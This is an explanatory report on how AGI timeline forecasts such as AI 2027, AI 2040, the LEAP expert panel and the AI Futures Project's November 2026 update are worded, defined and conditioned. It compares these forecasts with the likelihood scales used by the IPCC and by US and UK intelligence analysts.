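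Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of it, and that it agreed well with projections to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions were already below the pathway. The two sides were partly discussing different periods, since a pathway can be a good guide to 2050 but a poor one to 2100. The climate panel's 2021 report noted that researchers considered emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 unlikely, given recent changes in energy.

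The episode supports Schneider's warning that people will supply a probability if the authors don't. But publishing one might not have prevented the misreading, since AI 2027 published its authors' medians and newspapers still treated the year in its title as a firm prediction.

### What the year in *AI 2040* stands for

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed AI 2027 with a second scenario, *AI 2040*. According to its announcement, the story is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The year in the new title is therefore the one to which the group would like governments to delay superintelligence, whereas 2027 was a year the group thought among the most likely for very powerful AI.

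The closest equivalent to the old 2027 is 2030 in the new story, though someone who saw only the two titles could conclude that the group had moved its forecast by 13 years. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that 2030 was the median of Thomas Larsen, the lead author, when work on the new story began, as 2027 had been Kokotajlo's for the first. The three-year difference therefore reflects a change of author as well as any change of mind. Kokotajlo expected things to move faster than in the new story. His median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

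By most definitions, AGI arrives in the story in 2035, five years before the 2040 date in the title. AI matches top human experts in every field that year, and governments then halt further progress while researchers work out how to make more capable systems safe.

The authors did not think the scenario was likely. Hamamoto reports that five of them gave Plan A, the agreement in the story, a 3% to 15% chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox give 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser wording may explain some of the difference. The chance that such an agreement leads to superintelligence in 2040 is lower still, because the agreement could collapse or follow a different timetable. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that superintelligence follows so soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow". He would wait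 until 2100 if the AI systems of the time advised doing so to be sure of safety.

One of the scenario's advisers, Richard Ngo, had recommended removing the dates so that people would not fixate on 2040. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, because he thought that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked one without them. His argument supports dates in the text, where a reader can see what happens in each year, more strongly than it supports a date in the title, a format that had already caused trouble.

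AI 2040 also estimated probabilities for the kind of political choice that Grübler and Nakicenovic thought unsuitable for such estimates. Its authors estimated the chances of Plan A and several alternatives, and gave the highest, 25% to 50%, to companies and countries racing ahead at nearly full speed. Readers can see from these figures that the authors recommend one future and expect another, which they could not learn from the story alone. But five people who had worked on the same project gave estimates for Plan A, and the highest was five times the lowest. That suggests the numbers are useful for little more than a rough ranking of the options.

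### Sets of scenarios without probabilities

Governments have mostly published several scenarios side by side. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and in the last scenario AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks by 2030. They assign no probabilities because they consider the future too uncertain, and they found too little evidence to rule out any of the four.

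The British set has five scenarios, grouped into three levels of AI capability. Only in the most advanced does AI outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The Government Office for Science placed estimates of likelihood outside the scope of the work. (The Bank of England has also made more use of scenarios, though for economic forecasts.)

A set of scenarios avoids the main weakness of a single story, since nobody can mistake five different futures for one prediction. A department can also use the set to check whether a policy would work in every scenario. But readers may count the scenarios to get probabilities, as Schneider worried, and this can produce numbers that nobody forecast. A reader who treats the OECD's four scenarios as equally likely will give human-level AI by 2030 a 25% chance. The same method gives the most advanced British scenario 20%, or 33% if the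 reader counts the three capability levels instead.

Counting scenarios fails as a way to estimate probability because of how they are chosen. For the first version of the British set, the team took five uncertainties, such as how capable AI will be and how far countries will cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed implausible or inconsistent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. A scenario could therefore be chosen for being different from the others, even if it was unlikely.

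One practical reason not to give each British scenario a probability is that the probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The Government Office for Science says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government. The three capability levels are easier to separate, and the office could have given a range for each without estimating the chance of every political and economic detail.

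Choosing which scenarios to include is a judgement about likelihood. The OECD paper, which used information up to October 2025, treats a plateau at about the capabilities of that time as plausible. The British report, published in June 2026, has no such scenario, and one of its main findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. A complete halt was evidently considered too unlikely to include, but readers have to infer this from its absence.

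### What detail adds

Writing a detailed story can reveal problems that a probability distribution over arrival years would not show. In AI 2040, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could take over programming. It then realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. It went back and added an urgent programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and says that this also changed its policy priorities. Lifland's team tried to write an ending for AI 2027 in which a long slowdown gave researchers enough time to make AI safe, but could not find one whose international politics seemed realistic.

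Readers can also start checking a detailed story long before its final date. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they wrote AI 2027 partly because concrete predictions make it possible to see years later who was right. A forecast of AGI's arrival can be checked against only one outcome, but a dated story contains dozens of smaller claims, such as how large data centres will be or what AI agents will be able to do, and many of these can be checked within months. Checks like these produced the estimate that events had moved at 70% to 90% of AI 2027's pace.

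In the five-step story, each step that happens raises the chance that the whole story comes true. That chance starts at 17% and rises to 24% after one step, 34% after two, and 49% after three. If a step fails, the story can no longer come true as written, though AGI may still arrive by another route. These numbers hold only if the 70% estimates were right. Someone who sees several early steps happen may also decide that the author understands the subject and raise the estimates for the later steps.

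A scenario's early successes can be weak evidence about its later steps. The first part of AI 2027 mostly continues trends that were visible when it came out, and many people who reject its ending could have predicted the same things. The most informative checks are the points where the story differs from what its critics expect. In AI 2027, many of those points come late, when AI begins to speed up its own development.

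## Which event, and on what condition

AI taking over AI research and AI becoming able to do every office job are different events, and one forecaster may expect them years apart. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland's median for AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company was mid-2032. A few weeks later, his median for AGI was January 2035. A reporter could have quoted either year as when Lifland expected powerful AI. Two forecasters with identical views can also publish different years if they are forecasting different events, or if only one assumes that nobody will slow AI development down.

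The definition matters more as the event gets closer. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, argues in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. For example, Cotra expected that within a couple of years AI could keep AI research moving without any people, however slowly, and thought this might already be true. Cotra expected it to take perhaps two more years before losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, and up to another year before research would go faster without people. Depending on the definition, Cotra could fairly have said that AI would automate AI research in two, four or five years.

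### Milestones with a test attached

Lifland and his co-authors mostly avoid the word AGI in their technical work and forecast narrower milestones instead. The table lists four of these milestones from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | Meaning | Hypothetical test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can replace the whole coding staff of a company building AGI | Using 5% of the company's computing power, it gets as much coding done alone as the human coders would without AI |
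| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Can fully automate AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete | It qualifies as an AC and, using 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff who all match the company's best researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
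| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional | The TED-AI test, passed at that higher level |

When the AI Futures Project plots its authors' AGI forecasts, it uses TED-AI as the definition.

Other groups define the event differently. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a result that its author regards as a forecast of either an AC or a SAR, because the model does not separate programming from the skill of choosing good experiments. That skill is what distinguishes the two milestones in the AI Futures Project's model.

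The definition of an event can also change while its name stays the same. In the research behind AI 2027, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) had to match the company's best researchers as if there were 30 times as many of them, each working 30 times as fast. Since December 2025, it has only had to match the best researchers. Because the new definition is easier to meet, a SAR forecast made in 2026 would give an earlier date than one made in 2025 even if the forecasters had learned nothing new.

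All four tests concern what AI could do, so an AI could pass them before anyone lost a job. A forecast discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work* gives AGI of that kind a 25% chance by 2027. One reader argued that the forecaster should therefore be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But the forecaster treated the spread of AI through the economy as a separate event and allowed up to ten years for it in the central case.

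The forecast date also depends on who has to know about the AI. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder internally, which could be months before any customer sees it. Metaculus opened two questions in 2020 asking when someone will publicly announce a general AI system. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school-leaver's maths exam and learn an Atari game. The harder one requires a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose the machine, score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a detailed model car by following instructions. An AI that could do every remote job would still fail the model car requirement if nobody had built it a good enough robot.

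### What the expert panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute published the results of the panel's eighth wave in June 2026. The date most likely to reach the public was 2050, the experts' median forecast for AGI.

For this question, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The standard for the professionals is their performance in 2025. (A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) words the event differently, as AI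 that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. They gave the probability of such agreement before 2100, and then the year in which they expected it if it happened at all. The median expert gave 80%, and the median year, if agreement happens, was 2050. On the same condition, the experts put a 25% probability on agreement before about 2039 and 75% on agreement before about 2065.

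So 2050 is not the date by which the experts thought AGI had an even chance. The conditional figures have to be multiplied by 80% first:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The total probability reaches 50% around 2057, halfway between the last two dates. This date is approximate because the calculation multiplies the median answers to separate questions. Still, leaving out the condition moves the panel's date about seven years earlier, and the institute leaves it out in its own heading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

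A majority of experts might also take some time to agree that AGI has arrived, so the panel's date would be later than the actual arrival. The institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. In an earlier wave, it asked experts what share of panellists would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that nobody had asked the panellists for probabilities. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid-progress scenario.

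These details explain only part of the gap between LEAP's forecasts and those of the AI 2027 authors. LEAP's AGI and TED-AI are about equally demanding, and Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030 a few months before the survey. The delay before experts agree or a product goes on sale could not plausibly be close to 20 years, so most of this disagreement is real.

### How wording moved the answers of AI researchers

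The strongest evidence that wording matters is the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned in the first section, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. Its dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the differences between its questions are still relevant.

The AI Futures Project reports that researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task without help, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Because occupations are made up of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. People who think about whole occupations may picture obstacles such as regulation or customers who prefer a human, even though the question concerns only what machines could do.

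The form of the question also mattered, because asking for a probability produced later dates than asking for a year. Grace and colleagues combined both forms in their published medians, so a newspaper that reports "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" is giving the figure for one of two events, averaged over two ways of asking.

### A year without an event

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, ends the annual State of AI Report with predictions for the next 12 months. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) promises to grade them later, which few forecasters do. The report counts two of the ten predictions from 2025 as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

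Most of the new predictions describe an event an outsider could look for, such as a US state passing a law that makes businesses accept cancellations from customers' AI agents. The full text of the last one is "AGI 2027," which doesn't specify what would count as AGI.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the prediction comes with no definition. Benaich's rule is to grade a prediction with several conditions against all of them, not just the easiest, but this prediction has no conditions. The timing is also unclear, because the next report is due in autumn 2027, before the year is over.

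Without a definition of AGI, people could disagree about whether Benaich's prediction had come true even before he made it. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the policy writer Dean Ball had suggested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, met that definition. Cotra and others disagreed. If people using the same definition can't agree, Benaich will be able to defend almost any grade he gives a prediction that lacks one.

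Someone else can supply the missing definition. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, did this for a forecast by Anthropic. It used descriptions by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to list what such an AI should be able to do, including automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It proposed treating the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could do none of the things on the list by the start of July 2027. This test is usable, although Anthropic could still say that it had meant something else.

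### What a forecast assumes

A forecast may apply only to some futures, even when the event is precisely defined. The 2025 forecast behind AI 2027 assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the AI companies themselves.

The authors did not stick to this consistently. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, acknowledged that they had not been clear about whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody intervened. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but they had hardly thought about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Any difference between their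 medians from before and after that August may therefore reflect a change of assumption as well as a change of mind.

An invented example shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. The forecaster also thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening. The overall probability is:

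0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%

The milestone has a more than 50% chance of happening under the condition and a slightly less than 50% chance without it. A newspaper that reports the first probability but omits the condition wrongly implies that the milestone will probably happen.

Which number is more useful depends on the reader. The authors thought the conditional one was more informative. That is true for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because the conditional number is a forecast of what will happen if the government does nothing. Someone deciding whether to retrain for a new career needs the overall probability, which includes the chance that governments act. To get it from the AI Futures Project's figures, this reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and what effect it would have.

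### The update of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's next forecast followed within three months. On 5 November METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone that Lifland and colleagues used.

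METR's estimate of the speed-up surprised the forecasters. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If METR was right, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which had seemed too fast as recently as that summer.

On 10 November they published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In it, all the authors forecast that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so as a group they did not say whether this was more likely than not.

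The title names a different event, an intelligence explosion, which is a period in which AI has taken over AI research and improves itself faster and faster. A SAR could start one, but simulations in the authors' December 2025 model ranged from superintelligence within months to an explosion that stalled until companies had more computing power. A SAR that arrived in December 2027 would also leave no time for an explosion that year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) judged METR's findings to be strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

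The title also has no condition, which is odd because the authors argue in the same post for a pause in frontier AI development. If governments or companies follow that advice, the forecast no longer applies. Cotra (2026) had discussed the METR report four days earlier in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and kept a condition in the subtitle, which begins "If acceleration compounds".

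The phrase "looks like" replaces the probabilities with a hedge, but nothing conveys the spread of dates behind the forecast. The methods used to date a SAR gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from the full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, and the latest came from extending a trend in how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work.

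The title also doesn't show how much the forecast depends on one source. The forecasters call METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the biggest single influence on their new forecast. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of the report.

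The phrase "after all" suggests that the authors had returned to an earlier prediction, but 2027 was only close to their most likely year when they published AI 2027.

### How others retold it

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accurately reports both forecasts and defines TED-AI, but then sums up the forecasts as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. By the AI Futures Project's definitions, superintelligence is a step beyond TED-AI, and the forecasters had not called even TED-AI likely.

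On 19 November the military news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). In its headline, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This is vaguer than Tadepalli's summary but more accurate about the probability, since readers can infer from "may" and "as soon as" that such AI could well come later.

| Version | Event | Chance | Condition |
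|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, title | Intelligence explosion in 2027 | "Looks like" | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, text | SAR in 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, text | TED-AI before 2028 | 35% to 65% | Not repeated, but standard since August |
| 新智元, headline | SAR next year | "May" | None |
| Tadepalli, summary | Superintelligence in 2027 | None | None |
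| Croxton, headline | Superintelligence as soon as next year | "May" | None |

In the table, only the Chinese headline names the event the authors thought likely, and the article below it also gives the condition. That headline is not longer than the others, so lack of space does not explain why the authors' own title named something else.

Tadepalli's criticism shows why it matters which event is being forecast. METR measured only how AI was speeding up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but think progress in other fields will depend on things such as collecting new data. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about those other fields. Someone who hears only "superintelligence in 2027" would not know that the forecast has two steps, or that the new evidence supports only the first.

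Tadepalli also doubts the first step. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training models could not explain the speed-up, but it did not rule out growth in computing power for experiments, which a company would expand if AI made its researchers more productive. And if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, a figure Tadepalli had earlier used to explain METR's result, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. A SAR is defined as the point at which a company would give up all of its researchers to keep its AI. OpenAI's question understates AI's progress because it compared the newest models with an older model instead of with no AI.

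*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) addresses the confusion about events directly. It lists six things that people may be counting down to, including a given capability, an effect in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction. But a few paragraphs earlier, Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for both a SAR and a TED-AI, reasoning that one would quickly lead to the other.

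Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and explicitly disagreed with the AI Futures Project. This time both forecasts cover the same event and year, so the disagreement looks real, though small. But Mowshowitz stated no condition for that figure, and wrote separately that a deliberate slowdown would lengthen timelines. If the figure already accounts for a possible slowdown, the two forecasts could be even closer.

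## Likelihood words and the climate panel's scale

When the AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 that AI able to do all AI research would "likely" arrive in 2027, readers had to guess how probable "likely" was. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have faced the same problem for decades, and several have responded by assigning each likelihood word a range of probabilities.

In 1951, Sherman Kent of the CIA and other American intelligence officials called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked what odds they had in mind. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

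Kent and a colleague drew up a table matching phrases to odds. They began with 11 phrases but settled on five, because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. Kent's own estimate for Yugoslavia would have been "probable" by this table.

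Kent also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was giving language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent conceded the second point, and experiments with climate reports have since supported it.

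### The IPCC's terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors a longer list. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
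| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95% to 100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0% to 5%).

The ranges overlap because all but one run to 0% or 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader could reasonably take "likely" to exclude "very likely", since Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, and an author who thought an event 95% probable should have written "very likely". The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so a probability of 65% can count as "likely".

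When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution or a numerical range to likelihood words. They also say that authors should never use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

A separate scale covers the strength of the evidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, on five levels from "very low" to "very high". The levels have no percentages, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading them as probabilities. A likelihood word without a confidence level implies that confidence is high or very high.

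The IPCC kept this guidance unchanged for its sixth assessment and is now working on the seventh. Its *Background material* (2026) for two workshops in February, a document the panel has not formally endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, argue that confidence levels often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. They propose basing confidence levels for climate policies on systematic reviews.

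### How people read the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the report's authors had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw the likelihood words without numbers, another could open the official scale at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

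| Term | Official range | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The estimates were too close to 50%, especially for the most extreme terms. Without numbers in the sentence, the typical volunteer gave "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely". The volunteers also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

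Access to the official scale helped only a little. Volunteers who saw only the words gave ranges for these four terms that lay entirely inside the official ones about 6% of the time, compared with about 14% for those who could open the scale. Including numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

Even then, the typical estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%, although the sentence gave a range below 10%. The wording of the test may be partly responsible, because some of the sentences with negative terms contained a second negative, such as a statement that heatwaves were very unlikely not to become more frequent.

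Of the two groups that saw numbers in the sentence, one saw the full official range and the other saw a narrower range inside it, between 5 and 10 percentage points wide. For "very likely", a typical volunteer in the first group thought values across a 23-point span would fit, compared with 11 points in the second. People therefore notice how precise a number is, and a forecaster who can give a narrower range than the standard one has a reason to do so.

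The volunteers all came from around one American university. In 2012 the same three researchers published a similar experiment with a national American sample, and people again read the terms as too close to 50%. How people read the words was related to their political ideology and views on climate change, which had not been clear in the first experiment. But putting numbers beside the words improved understanding whatever people's views were.

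The largest test covered 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises the results. One group saw the sentences together with the official scale, as a reader of the report would. The other saw the numbers beside each word. This is how often their estimates fell inside the official range:

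| Term | With the scale only | With numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

In every country, readers with only the scale gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers who also saw the numbers gave estimates closer to what the IPCC intended in every country, and their interpretations of the terms were more alike across languages. Still, more than half of the estimates for every term were outside the official range.

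One reason may be that the official ranges don't match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built new scales from the meanings people already give to the words. They used American answers to set the boundaries and tested them on Australian and British ones. According to Budescu, about 40% of estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of this gain probably comes from wider ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", since estimates are more likely to fall inside a wider range. The new scales also did better than those used by the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence.

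Budescu recommended that the IPCC bring the numerical ranges for its likelihood words closer to ordinary usage, stop the ranges from overlapping, and always print the range beside the word. Authors with better information could narrow the range, for example to "likely (65% to 75%)". Verma, Howgego and Padma, covering the 24-country study for the news site SciDev.Net, reported that two Indian IPCC authors disagreed about printing the numbers.

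Wintle and colleagues (2019) found a similar result with the likelihood scale used by US intelligence agencies. In an online experiment with 924 people, estimates matched the official ranges 32% of the time when people saw only the words and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the word. Adding a link to the full scale, or a box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the word, made little difference. A forecaster who defines "likely" in a footnote should therefore expect most readers to use their own definition.

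Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that a negative term such as "unlikely" can also make people think that scientists disagree or have little evidence. A positive phrase such as "a small probability" describes the same chance without suggesting either. The choice of wording could matter for the early part of an AGI forecast, where a forecaster may want to warn people about an event that will probably not happen.

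### The same word on different scales

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015. British analysts have a "probability yardstick", and this report gives the version they used in the early 2020s.

| United States | Probability | United Kingdom | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1% to 5% | Remote chance | 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5% to 20% | Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
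| Unlikely | 20% to 45% | Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45% to 55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55% to 80% | Likely | 55% to 75% |
| Very likely | 80% to 95% | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to 99% | Almost certain | 95% to 100% |

The US and UK intelligence scales mostly agree on "likely", but the IPCC's "likely" starts 11 percentage points higher. A 60% chance is therefore "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. An 85% chance is "very likely" on the US scale and "highly likely" on the UK scale, but the IPCC's most specific term for it is "likely".

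The American ranges meet but do not overlap. The British ranges have gaps between them, so an exactly even chance has no term. The British scale also includes the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban, "possibility" with an adjective, but gives it a definite range.

### What the words would mean for AGI

The scales can be tried out on the invented forecast from the first section, in which AGI has a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2027:

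| AGI arrives by the end of | Probability | IPCC | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 31% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2030 | 62% | About as likely as not | Likely | Likely |
| 2035 | 80% | Likely | Likely or very likely | Highly likely |

For 2030, the IPCC's extra term "more likely than not" would be more informative, because the reader would know which side of 50% the forecast is on.

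The most likely year of arrival, 2027, has a probability of 16%, which all three scales class as "unlikely" or lower. When a forecast is spread over many years, usually no single year is probable enough for a stronger term. Calling arrival "likely in 2027" is therefore a bold claim, because the IPCC's definition of "likely" requires at least about two thirds of the probability to fall in that year.

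Lifland and colleagues made this claim about AI that can fully automate AI research, but did not define "likely". If they meant 60%, the word fits the intelligence scales but not the IPCC's. In the same paper, they gave AI that can do all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Readers can understand that range without a scale, and it almost exactly matches the IPCC's "about as likely as not".

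Their first forecast also assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. For conditional findings, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest judging the condition and the result separately. This matters in the previous section's example, where a milestone had a 60% chance if nobody slowed AI down but a 47.5% chance overall. Dropping the condition would change the milestone's label on the American scale from "likely" to "roughly even chance", but on the IPCC's scale it would stay "about as likely as not".

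The sentence "superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year", close to Defense One's headline, contains no term from these scales. Kent listed "may" and "might" as equivalents of "possible", so by his rules the sentence gives no odds. It would be true whether the probability were 2% or 90%. "As soon as" indicates that the date is early, but not how much of the probability lies that early. The AI Futures Project similarly wrote in January 2026 that AGI and superintelligence "might be built soon". A reader recommended in the comments that the project use a consistent set of probability words.

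"A serious possibility" is little better. Kent's colleagues took it to mean anything from 20% to 80%. With a range that wide, the phrase could describe the chance of AGI in the invented forecast by any deadline from late April 2027 to the end of 2035.

A standard scale would narrow these meanings, but two problems specific to AGI would remain. The first is that the event is often undefined. Budescu and colleagues found that people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights", which is vague, than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not be the cause. Still, readers of "AGI is likely by 2030" have to interpret both "AGI" and "likely", and a scale defines only "likely".

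The other problem is that people can read a probability word differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are, and Mastrandrea and colleagues mention evidence of this. Someone who believes AGI could cause human extinction may therefore read "unlikely by 2027" differently from someone who expects a better office assistant, even if both have seen the same definition.

### One word for one deadline

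A likelihood word describes the chance of a single claim, so it cannot show how a forecast is spread over the years. In the invented forecast, "about as likely as not" fits every deadline from late February 2028 to early February 2032. "Likely" is then the most informative main term until the middle of 2048, even though the probability of arrival by the deadline rises by 24 percentage points over those 16 years.

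A likelihood word for each of several deadlines gives a rough outline of the distribution. The invented forecaster could say that AGI is unlikely by the end of 2027, about as likely as not by the end of 2030 and likely by the end of 2035. But a second forecaster who gives 12%, 35% and 67% for the same deadlines would use the same three terms. If the second forecaster spreads the probability evenly between the last two deadlines, the median is in May 2033, more than three and a half years after the first forecaster's.

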